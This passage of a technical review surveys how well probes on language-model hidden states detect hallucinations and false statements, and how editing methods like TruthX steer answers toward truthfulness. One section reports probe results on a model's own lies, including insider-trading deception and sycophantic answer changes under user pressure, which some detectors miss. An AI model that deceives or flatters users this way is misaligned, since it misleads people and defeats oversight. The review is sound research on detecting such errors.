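If a detector fails on a new subject because the hidden states mostly reflect the subject, removing information about the question might help. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tested this idea with a method called question-answer orthogonal decomposition. At each layer, it takes the hidden state *q* of the question's last token and the hidden state *a* of the answer's last token, and computes

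*v* = *a* − ((*a*·*q*)/‖*q*‖²)*q*.

The subtracted term is the part of *a* that lies along *q*. For example, with *q* = (1, 1) and *a* = (3, 1), *a*·*q* is 4 and ‖*q*‖² is 2, so the method subtracts (2, 2) and keeps (1, −1). It then selects the layers and coordinates whose class means differ most relative to their variance. A small neural network trained with cross-entropy classifies the result.

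The researchers trained on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions together and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives AUROC on BioASQ. The last column gives the score for the same method when trained on BioASQ itself.

| Language model | SAPLMA | Question's direction removed | Question added back | Direction removed, trained on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
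| Llama-2-7B | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.800 |

When transferred to BioASQ, the new method scored only about 0.02 lower than when trained on it, whereas SAPLMA scored 0.17 to 0.26 lower. Adding the question's hidden state back always improved results on familiar datasets but worsened them on BioASQ.

The projection accounts for part of the improvement. With Qwen3-14B, Yao and colleagues first applied their selection of layers and coordinates to the answer's hidden states without removing anything, and AUROC rose from SAPLMA's 0.553 to 0.661. Adding the projection raised it to 0.767, so each step contributed about half the gain. With Qwen3-30B, the projection contributed 0.052 of a total gain of 0.139. All these results come from a single random seed.

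A probe on the question alone scored 0.711 on BioASQ with Qwen3-14B, higher than the probe on the answer alone. As in the *DRIFT* experiments, question difficulty seems to transfer well. Removing one direction may not eliminate this information, because the answer's hidden state depends on the question in many other ways. In the 14B model, a measure of how closely the hidden states align with their source dataset fell from 0.207 to 0.114, still well above zero.

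Contrastive training can address this problem more directly by pushing apart the true and false answers to the same question. The projection is more useful for a model's own answers, which often lack such pairs.

### Unfamiliar wording

Many test sets for new wording leave it unclear whether a failure comes from the detector or the hidden states. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these causes by training new probes on each altered set of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text and equals 20 if a language model gives every token a probability of 1/20.

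With Llama-3.1-8B, linear and neural probes both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised perplexity. It also fell on TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (science questions) and MMLU (exam questions). On MMLU, the decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for all questions, so the model's lack of knowledge does not fully explain it.

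Unfamiliarity does not explain every result. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other changes did. The decline was also small in most tests of the two Gemma-3 models. Some of the Gemma slopes are zero to two decimals, which could mean either that the hidden states are very robust or that the probe had learned nothing. Some alterations may also have changed a statement's meaning. For example, a random typo can turn 1789 into 1799 and make the original label wrong.

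Haller and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more brittle, because the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and −0.43 for the 8-billion one. This comparison is doubtful because a larger model usually assigns lower perplexity to the same altered text, so an equal fall in AUROC would span a narrower range of perplexity and produce a steeper slope. The researchers call the slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with a single predictor cannot be below −1.

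Lin, Hong and colleagues used paraphrases as similar pairs, and altered copies could be used the same way. This would teach an encoder to ignore changes in wording that leave the relevant information intact. It would help much less when even a newly trained probe can no longer separate true from false statements.

Negation is one of the changes that leave the information intact, since the new probes did about as well on negated statements as on the originals. But a probe trained only on affirmative statements can still fail completely on negated ones.

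### Why negation can reverse a detector

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of this kind. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both kinds of statement.

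An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranked every pair of true and false statements in the wrong order. Its scores must contain information about the answer, because an uninformative probe tested on 478 statements would have an AUROC near 0.5, with a standard error of only about 0.03. Multiplying all the scores by −1 would turn an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so 0 would become 1.

The reversal makes sense if the early layers represent whether the city and country belong together but have not yet combined this with the word "not".

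| Statement | City and country match | Negated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes | yes |

A probe can learn to detect matches because a match always means that an affirmative statement is true, but in a negated statement a match always means that the statement is false. Poulis and colleagues found evidence of a change across layers. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that keeps its meaning explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the direction that keeps its meaning was stronger.

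A user cannot simply reverse the scores, because that would correct the ranking for one type of statement, affirmative or negated, and spoil it for the other. If a test set had equal numbers of both, and the scores ranked one type perfectly and the other in exactly the reverse order, the overall AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance. Reporting results separately for each type would show both signals.

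To prevent the reversal, some similar pairs should combine a true affirmative statement with a true negated one, such as the first and last rows of the table. An encoder that only detects matches would keep these two apart, so the loss would penalise it. If an early layer contained only the two features in the table, no linear probe could separate the classes, because the four statements would form the corners of a square with the true ones diagonally opposite. An encoder with non-linear steps could separate them. This advantage would shrink in the middle layers, where the language model has already combined the features and a linear probe is enough.

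Performance can also drop when the subject stays the same but the statement takes more steps to check. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are both in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on the counting statements reached 0.82. At some layers, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also sharply lowered the AUROC of probes trained without this question, so a detector should use the same prompt in training and in use.

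### From factual errors to lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one probe works for different kinds of falsehood. They collected true and false statements of definition, empirical fact, logic and fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. Logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on each kind, and a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. Language models wrote most of these statements, so shared writing patterns may explain some of the transfer.

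The probes also worked on some sets of the model's own deceptive answers, for example about insider trading, but failed on two new kinds of lie:

- In the sycophancy data, the model first answers a science or mathematics question. It then receives the question again from a user who claims expertise and favours a particular answer. The response counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's.
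- In the expectation-inverted data, the model processes true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement counts as a lie here because the user expects a false one.

Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds scored only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing its lie scores would give 0.72, so it had learned something about truth, but with the opposite sign. Its training labels had led it to give true statements high lie scores, which the ordinary test counted as mistakes.

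The ordinary probes scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data, where the labels are reversed. They would have scored close to 0 if they had still measured literal truth, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to have changed the hidden states in a way that disrupted what the probes measured.

A single probe trained on all the data together worked well on every kind, about as well as the best separate probes. So one direction works for all of them, although training on one kind usually fails to find it. Dataset-specific directions also exist. After Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared between datasets, new probes were still highly accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. A high score on one dataset therefore doesn't show whether a detector has learned a shared direction or a dataset-specific one.

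They also found a better way to compare two probes than the ordinary cosine between their weights. For weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, they compute

*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √((*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the two coordinates of a hidden state vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is −24/26 ≈ −0.92, which suggests that the probes disagree almost completely. The correlation of their scores is 75/125 = 0.6, because most of the variation lies along the first coordinate, where they agree. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Lee and colleagues found nearly orthogonal mean-shift directions, but this therefore does not show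 that detectors trained on different datasets must disagree. The measure cannot replace a transfer test, because it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the target dataset.

The failure on sycophancy also depends on how developers trained the language model. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of falsehood scored 0.74 on sycophancy with the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 with the version trained to act as an assistant. A detector may therefore need new training examples after its language model is trained further, even if the subjects and wording stay the same.

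These results make it important to decide what the label should mean before forming contrastive pairs. In the sycophancy data, a response counts as a lie if the model first gives a wrong answer and then adopts the user's correct one, even though the response is true. Training the encoder to place this response near hallucinated answers would teach it to treat a correct answer as an error. The expectation-inverted labels would cause the same problem for every true statement. An encoder meant to detect factual errors should keep the factual label under every prompt, and its similar pairs should include true statements made with and without pressure to lie. Detecting sycophancy requires a separate label for whether the model changed its answer to please the user.

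## Experiments that edit the representation

A feature can separate true from hallucinated answers without influencing what the model writes. If true answers tend to be longer, for example, a detector can use information about length in the hidden state, but changing that information would not correct a false answer. To test whether a direction influences the answers, researchers shift the hidden states along it while the model is answering. If the answers become more truthful, and shifts of the same size in other directions have no such effect, the direction affects the model's behaviour.

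Editing experiments are harder with a contrastive encoder because the language model does not use the encoder's output. The researcher also needs a decoder, a second network that converts a change in the encoder's space into a change in the language model's vectors.

### How TruthX separates meaning from truthfulness

In *TruthX*, Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) trained such a pair of networks on supplied answers. The language model processes each TruthfulQA question once with a true answer and once with a false one. In every layer, TruthX records the outputs of the attention module and the feed-forward module, which the model adds to the hidden state. To reduce differences in wording, it keeps only the tokens that occur in both answers. From "It brings no bad luck" and "It brings seven years of bad luck", it would keep "It", "brings", "bad" and "luck". The vectors for "It" and "brings" are the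 same in both answers, because they depend only on earlier text. The vectors for "bad" and "luck" can differ, but they can also be affected by the word "no", so matching the tokens does not remove every effect of wording.

Two encoders process each recorded vector *x*. The semantic encoder produces *s*, which should hold the token's meaning, and the truthful encoder produces *t*. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, both encodings have 1,024. The decoder reconstructs the original vector as

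*x*′ = Dec(*s* + Attn(*s*, *t*)),

where Attn is an attention operation with *s* as the query and *t* as the key and value. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between *x* and *x*′.
- The truthful contrastive loss applies to *t*. A vector's positives are the vectors from all answers with the same label, whatever the question or token. Its negatives are the vectors from all answers with the other label.
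- The semantic contrastive loss applies to *s*. A vector's only positive is the same token's vector in the other answer to the question. Its negatives are the vectors of other tokens from answers with its own label.
- The editing loss swaps *t* between a token's two vectors. From the *s* of the true answer and the *t* of the false one, the decoder must produce the vector from the false answer, and vice versa. The loss is again the mean squared error.

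Both contrastive losses have the form −log [Σ₊ exp(cos/τ) / Σ exp(cos/τ)], where the numerator sums over positives, the denominator sums over positives and negatives, and the temperature τ is 0.1. The sum over positives is inside the logarithm, which did worse than putting it outside in Khosla and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. With the sum inside, the loss can be small even when a class is scattered. For example, if one positive has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor, and another positive and a negative both have −0.5, this loss is almost zero, whereas the standard version, with the sum outside, is about 7.

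The editing direction δ is the average *t* of the true answers minus the average *t* of the false ones. This is the mean-shift direction in the truthful space, with its sign reversed. While the model answers a new question, TruthX computes

Δ = Dec(*s* + Attn(*s*, *t* + δ)) − Dec(*s* + Attn(*s*, *t* − δ))

and replaces *x* with *x* + αΔ. The two decoded vectors come from points 2δ apart. If the decoding were linear, a strength α of 1 would therefore move the vector by twice the gap between the class averages. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 1 for free answers and 4.5 for multiple choice, which would be nine times the gap.

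A model with 32 layers has 64 modules. For each module, the researchers measured on validation data how often *t* was closer, by cosine similarity, to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class. They edited only the ten modules where this happened most often.

### Gains and controls on TruthfulQA

Zhang and colleagues trained and validated on half of TruthfulQA, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and the main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Across 13 models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this score rose by about 20 percentage points on average, ranging from 2 points for ChatGLM3-6B to 34 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used in most of the further experiments. MC1, the share of multiple-choice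 questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability, rose by about 15 points on average. These results are from 2024, and the models are now old and small.

The informativeness score is needed because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Editing Llama-2-7B-Chat's representations raised the truthful share of its answers from 37.0% to 73.0% and the informative share from 86.3% to 89.7%. The edited model gave replies like "no comment" to 87 of the 817 questions. Even if the unedited model gave none, these replies could explain at most 11 of the 36 points gained in the truthful share. When the encodings had only 64 coordinates, the truthful share reached 78.6%, but the number of such replies rose to 147 and the informative share fell to 80.9%.

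The encoder learned from supplied answers, but the edit changed answers that the model wrote itself. The direction, whatever it represents, therefore affects what the model generates as well as how it processes text it is given.

Zhang and colleagues also edited Llama-2-7B-Chat along other directions.

| Edit | MC1 |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Along δ | 54.2% |
| Against δ | 15.5% |
| Random direction in the truthful space | 35.0% |
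| Random direction at right angles to δ | 34.9% |
| Class difference in the semantic space | 34.6% |

δ clearly has a special role within the truthful space. But the random controls are weaker than they look, because the decoder may have learned to respond only to differences between true and false encodings, so a random change to *t* might hardly change the model's own vector. A fairer control would add a random vector of the same length as αΔ directly to *x*. The semantic control has a similar weakness, because the semantic loss pulls a token's two versions together and leaves little difference between the classes.

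Removing the contrastive losses also left MC1 at 34.6%, so this design depends on them. But the ablations do not include the simplest alternative, adding the raw difference between the class averages to the same ten modules. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much the encoder contributes.

### The same edit in other hands

Two later studies report results for TruthX with Llama-2-7B-Chat. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used the published TruthX model with GPT-4 as the judge. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuned Llama-2 judges and combined published figures with its own, so its results may not be fully independent.

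| Study | Truthful, before and after | Informative, before and after | MC1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 37.0%, 73.0% | 86.3%, 89.7% | 34.6%, 54.2% |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | 49.4%, 56.2% | 90.2%, 88.0% | 32.0%, 31.5% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 66.9%, 70.8% | 86.1%, 89.7% | 33.9%, 50.2% |

The share of the unedited model's answers rated truthful varies by 30 points between studies, nearly as much as the largest gain from editing, so the choice of judge and prompt evidently matters a great deal. MC1 is scored without a judge, so the judge can't explain the lack of gain in the second row. The cause may be the prompt or a weaker edit.

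The gains were also much smaller outside TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA-trained edit to multiple-choice versions of other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 59.6% on Natural Questions, but only from 66.75% to 66.79% on TriviaQA. On the three parts of FACTOR, a test of factual accuracy, it rose by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

One explanation is that the edit makes the model more sceptical. Every TruthfulQA question invites a misconception, so a general tendency to doubt what the question suggests would raise the score. This would also explain why the edit works almost as well with much less training data. With 40 questions for training and validation, the product of the truthful and informative shares reached 63.8%, compared with 65.8% for 408. So few examples cannot teach much about individual facts, so the edit must change something general, though this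 could still be a representation of truth rather than scepticism. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, which may also limit the gain on trivia.

A sharp fall in MC1 after a reversed edit is poor evidence by itself that the direction represents truth, because an edit transferred from an unrelated language model can also cause one. An edit trained on Llama-2-7B raised the MC1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 45.7%, but an edit trained on the unrelated Baichuan2-7B-Chat lowered it to 6.2%, which is worse than the result of moving against δ.

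### One edit for two kinds of error

An edit that reduces factual errors may harm other abilities. Wang, Li and colleagues tested TruthX on PDTB, a collection of texts annotated for how their parts relate to one another. The overall score, which is the product of three component scores, fell from 17.4% to 5.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from the component for counterfactual questions, which fell from 27.1% to 9.6%.

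Their own method, SPACE, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, looks for a subspace that factuality and faithfulness errors share:

1. The model processes correct and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA, for factuality, and PDTB, for faithfulness. SPACE records the output of every attention head.
2. It trains several probes per head with a contrastive loss on pairs. The dot product of two vectors' probe features, passed through a sigmoid, gives a probability that the loss compares with the pair's label.
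3. It keeps only the heads that rank among the best for both tasks.
4. It clusters the vectors from each task and subtracts the average of those outside the overlap between factuality and faithfulness clusters from the average of those inside it. A second contrastive loss, similar to a triplet loss, refines the resulting direction.
5. While the model answers, SPACE adds each selected head's direction, scaled by how much the recorded vectors vary along it.

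The published formulas do not always match this plan. A further loss is meant to make the probes orthogonal so that each captures something different, but its formula sums σ(θᵢ·θⱼ) over pairs of probes. For unit vectors, each term is 0.50 when the two probes are orthogonal and 0.27 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising the loss pushes probes towards opposite directions instead of right angles.

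Wang, Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the factuality and faithfulness regions must overlap. It assumes that λ*v* + (1 − λ)*u* lies in both regions for every *v* in the first, every *u* in the second and every λ from 0 to 1. Setting λ to 1 already puts every *v* in both regions, so the proof is circular.

After training on 20% of each benchmark and testing on the rest, SPACE raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's PDTB score from 17.4% to 26.1%. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 66.9% to 71.2% and the share of informative answers rose from 86.1% to 94.2%, so most of the improvement was in informativeness. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the share of truthful answers rose by 12 points. Edits using random vectors performed worse than SPACE's edits, and reversed edits performed much worse.

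An edit can improve both scores even if factuality and faithfulness do not share a subspace. For example, if factuality depended only on the first coordinate and faithfulness only on the second, adding (1, 1) would improve both. PDTB is also an unusual test of faithfulness, because it measures how well a model understands relations within a text rather than whether a summary adds unsupported claims, which RAGTruth does measure.

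### Logical validity and the effect of hedging

*Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model* (Wu, Bu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) applies nearly the same construction as TruthX to reasoning. Its Logic Control Framework has one encoder for content and one for logic. A contrastive loss separates the logic encodings of valid and invalid conclusions, and a swap loss like that of TruthX keeps logic out of the content encoding. To edit a vector, the method shifts its logic encoding by the difference between the class averages, decodes the result, and moves the original vector a fixed distance towards the decoded one.

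The test data cover 12 types of fallacy in 67 scenarios. Wu and colleagues held out 17 scenarios, which had new subjects but the same types of fallacy and format. The fallacious conclusions came from the dataset, but GPT-3.5 wrote the valid ones, and the researchers checked and revised them. The encoder could therefore separate the classes partly by GPT-3.5's style.

The share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's conclusions judged valid rose from 58.8% to 96.6% with a judge that the researchers had trained on these 12 fallacies, and from 70.6% to 83.8% with GPT-4 as the judge. Across six models, the gains were 16 to 42 points with the trained judge and 3 to 13 points with GPT-4.

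In a second task, the model picked the valid conclusion from four options, and the edit raised accuracy from 51.5% to 75.0%. Without the contrastive loss, accuracy fell back to 51.5%, but the trained judge still rated 93.6% of the generated conclusions as valid, so generation improved almost as much without the loss meant to define validity. Reconstruction error may partly explain this. The edit points from the original vector to the decoded one, so it includes the decoder's errors, and it always moves the vector a fixed distance, even if the logic encoding has hardly changed. TruthX largely avoids this problem by subtracting one decoded vector from another.

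The examples suggest another reason. Wu and colleagues note that the edits make answers less absolute and that reversed edits make them more absolute. Given the premise that many people think the garden needs watering, the unedited model answered that it does. The edited model answered, "The garden may need watering, but it is not a certainty."

Hedging improves validity, since a weaker conclusion needs less support, but it does not make an answer more accurate. In another example, the premise is that gardeners, who are experts, claim that flowers don't stay open forever. The edit towards validity made the model doubt this claim. The reversed edit produced the true statement "Flowers don't stay open forever".

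The same ambiguity affects edits for truthfulness because, as Marín noted, the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged. When asked whether learning music boosts thinking, Llama-2-7B-Chat named several cognitive benefits suggested by research. With TruthX, it wrote that there was some evidence but that the relationship was complex. Researchers could control for caution by training an edit on pairs of true answers that differ only in how confident they sound. If this edit raised the share of truthful answers as much as δ does, hedging would be enough to explain the gain.

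### Whether one correction suits every question

For every question, TruthX uses the same δ and SPACE adds the same vectors. Wang, Cao and colleagues argue that different questions need different corrections. For each question, they subtracted the average vector of a false answer from that of a correct one, at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and plotted the differences as arrows in two dimensions. Only some of the arrows followed the average direction.

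The difference between two answers reflects their content as well as their truth, so this plot does not show that a fixed correction fails. Suppose every difference contains a common part, (1, 0), plus a part that depends on content, which is (−2, 1) for one question and (2, −1) for another. The arrows are then (−1, 1) and (3, −1). Although the first arrow points partly against the common part, adding (1, 0) might still make both answers more truthful.

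The TruthFlow method predicts a correction from the question. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. The starting point is the hidden state *h* of the question's last token, and the end point is the correction *d*. The network learns to predict *d* − *h* from points *ud* + (1 − *u*)*h* between the two, with *u* from 0 to 1. For a new question, the network starts at *h* and reaches an estimated correction in 16 steps. TruthFlow keeps only the part of this estimate that lies along the 10 to 20 main directions of the training corrections. It multiplies the result by a strength factor and adds it to every token's hidden state at one layer.

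On the half of TruthfulQA held out for testing, the truthful share rose by an average of about 7 points across six models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 52.3% to 64.8%, but only to 53.6% without the restriction to the main directions. The two versions used different strengths, so the comparison is not exact. Still, much of the gain seems to depend on directions that many questions share, which weakens the case for separate corrections. Settling this would require a test that adds one average correction at the same layer and strength, which the ablations do not include.

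The transfer results give the argument some support. When Wang, Cao and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA and tested on HaluEval, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, inference-time intervention, which applies fixed corrections, lowered the share of truthful responses by 5 to 11 points. TruthFlow raised it by less than one point on each dataset. But TruthFlow's edits were also weaker on these datasets, with strengths of 0.5 to 1.5 compared with 4.3 on TruthfulQA, which made them less likely to do harm.

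### Correcting an error without reaching its cause

An edit can make answers more accurate without changing the process that produced the errors. Suppose a model generates "seven years of bad luck" because this phrase often follows mentions of smashed mirrors in its training text. An edit that makes the model give answers that contradict popular beliefs would correct this error but leave the association unchanged. Researchers could detect such an edit by testing the model on questions where the popular belief is true, because the edit would make those answers worse.

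The size of the edit also matters. Moving a vector by several times the gap between the classes may produce one unlike any that the model computes by itself. The later layers may respond to this unusual input differently from how they behave when the model makes an ordinary mistake. A more specific test would start from a false answer and change only the coordinate along δ, setting it to a value that occurs when the same model answers correctly.

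An edit may also need to affect more than one process. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues report that some cues to truthfulness depend on information passing from the question to the answer, while others come from the generated answer alone. An edit could act on the second kind of cue without fixing a faulty link between question and answer.

A failed edit is just as hard to interpret, because a signal can be present and easy to detect even when a particular edit doesn't change the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Editing only the module with the highest validation accuracy raised this product from 31.9% to 35.7%, while editing ten modules raised it to 65.5%. A researcher who had tried only the first edit might have concluded that the direction hardly matters, but the other modules may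 have kept supplying the original information. In the mean-shift study, adding the weights of the best detector likewise had almost no effect on the model's choices.

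## Whether the separated signal is the model's knowledge

Suppose a language model answers that a smashed mirror brings bad luck, and an encoder gives this answer a high hallucination score. Whether the score shows that the model knew the answer was false depends on what "knew" means. It can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

| What "the model knows" may mean | Evidence that bears on it |
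|---|---|
| The label can be read from the text | A text-only encoder separates the classes |
| The label can be computed from the hidden state | An encoder classifies new responses, and controls rule out memorisation |
| The information was available before the answer | A detector works on hidden states from before the first word of the answer |
| The model uses the information | Changing it in the hidden state changes the output as expected |
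| The model holds it as a belief | The signal is accurate, consistent under negation and rephrasing, similar across subjects, and guides the output |

On its own, a good AUROC on new responses shows only that the label can be computed from the hidden state.

### What control tasks measure

Hidden states preserve so much of the text that a flexible encoder with enough examples can learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this flexibility. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the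 real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its small advantage is weak evidence about ELMo.

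This control works because the same words occur in training and test data. Individual questions should not occur in both, so a control with randomly labelled responses scores about 0.5, and selectivity adds nothing to the ordinary AUROC. A more useful control shuffles the real labels only among examples that share a recurring feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On RAGTruth, a researcher could shuffle labels only among responses by the same model to the same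 task. If an encoder scored higher than that control, the difference could not come from recognising the task or the model.

Critics of control tasks agree that probes need a baseline but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The control is therefore a different kind of problem, which pure memorisation solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe, although another test in the same work ranked it best. The probe probably did well on the control because a hidden state identifies its word, which is most of what the control task requires. If so,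 high accuracy on the control reflects the representation as well as the probe.

These replies make low selectivity hard to interpret. High selectivity is inconclusive too, because a cue such as length would produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

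### Hallucinations that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, regardless of whether its answer is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use this association both in a correct answer about Obama's career and in the false answer that he was born there. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false, since he taught there.) When asked about the obscure Brenda Johnston, the model may write "Portland" without any such association.

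To separate the two kinds of error, they asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 questions about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in the public database Wikidata. They checked each answer against the database, using another language model as judge where simple matching failed. For each wrong answer, they then blocked attention to the person's name and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

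Cheang and colleagues next intervened layer by layer. They corrupted the hidden states of the name, blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the name in windows of five layers, and corrupted the hidden states of the last token. The same components mattered at the same layers for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but the effects were weaker for unassociated hallucinations. They acknowledge that the attention result follows from how they labelled the errors, but treat the other two results as independent support. Those results are only partly independent, because all three interventions act on the same chain from name to answer, and a strong effect at one link makes strong effects at the others likely.

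The hidden states of the last token showed the same pattern. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity was about 0.2 between pairs of correct answers and between pairs of associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 between pairs of unassociated hallucinations. When little information arrives from the name, the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many questions share. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as groups become more distinct, was 0.397 for unassociated hallucinations against correct answers and 0.002 for associated ones. The score depends on distances over all coordinates, so it can be near zero even when the groups have a usable difference along a single direction.

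The detection results are therefore more informative. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives AUROC for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
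| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors read only the prompt, so they use only information available before the answer. At that point, the hidden states clearly indicate whether the model has a strong association to draw on, but only weakly indicate whether that association gives the right answer. The weak signal is still real, since the 95% confidence interval for the detector that reads the last token's hidden state is 0.66 to 0.72. That detector used the final layer, which often does worse than a middle one.

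A person's popularity predicts unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the hidden states do. Much of what looks like the model's knowledge of an error may therefore be a sign that the person is obscure. Among the least popular people, 94% of the answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones, compared with 34% and 14% among the most popular. A detector that works mainly on obscure people will miss many of the errors about famous ones.

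Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to decline questions. After training on questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so outside the unassociated group its refusals did not depend on whether the answer was wrong. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that group only to 33%.

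The study covers four simple relations and short answers. Its labelling rule also splits a matter of degree into two classes. An error just below the average for correct answers counts as unassociated, although many correct answers must also fall below that average.

### Why a contrastive loss cannot restore a missing distinction

On new answers, an encoder trained with a contrastive loss can separate associated hallucinations from correct answers only if their hidden states already differ. Let *h* be the hidden state and *f* the trained encoder. The encoder applies the same function to every answer and has no access to the label of a new one, so if *h* has the same distribution for correct and hallucinated answers, *f*(*h*) does too. Any score computed from *f*(*h*) then has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

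The limit also applies when the distributions overlap only partly. Suppose hidden states fall into two regions. Region A contains 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the hallucinated ones, region B contains the rest, and nothing distinguishes the answers within a region. The best detector scores every answer in B higher than every answer in A. A random hallucinated answer then outranks a random correct one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. A contrastive encoder could map the two regions to compact clusters at opposite ends of a sphere, but each cluster would still contain both kinds of answer, so the AUROC would remain 0.60.

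The limit depends on the information in the input, so a single probe's score does not establish it. An encoder might exceed the 0.69 for Llama by using a non-linear pattern, a middle layer or the hidden states of the answer. If the distinction is absent from all of these, the detector needs a different input, such as a retrieved document that states where Obama was born.

### One signal from the question, another from the answer

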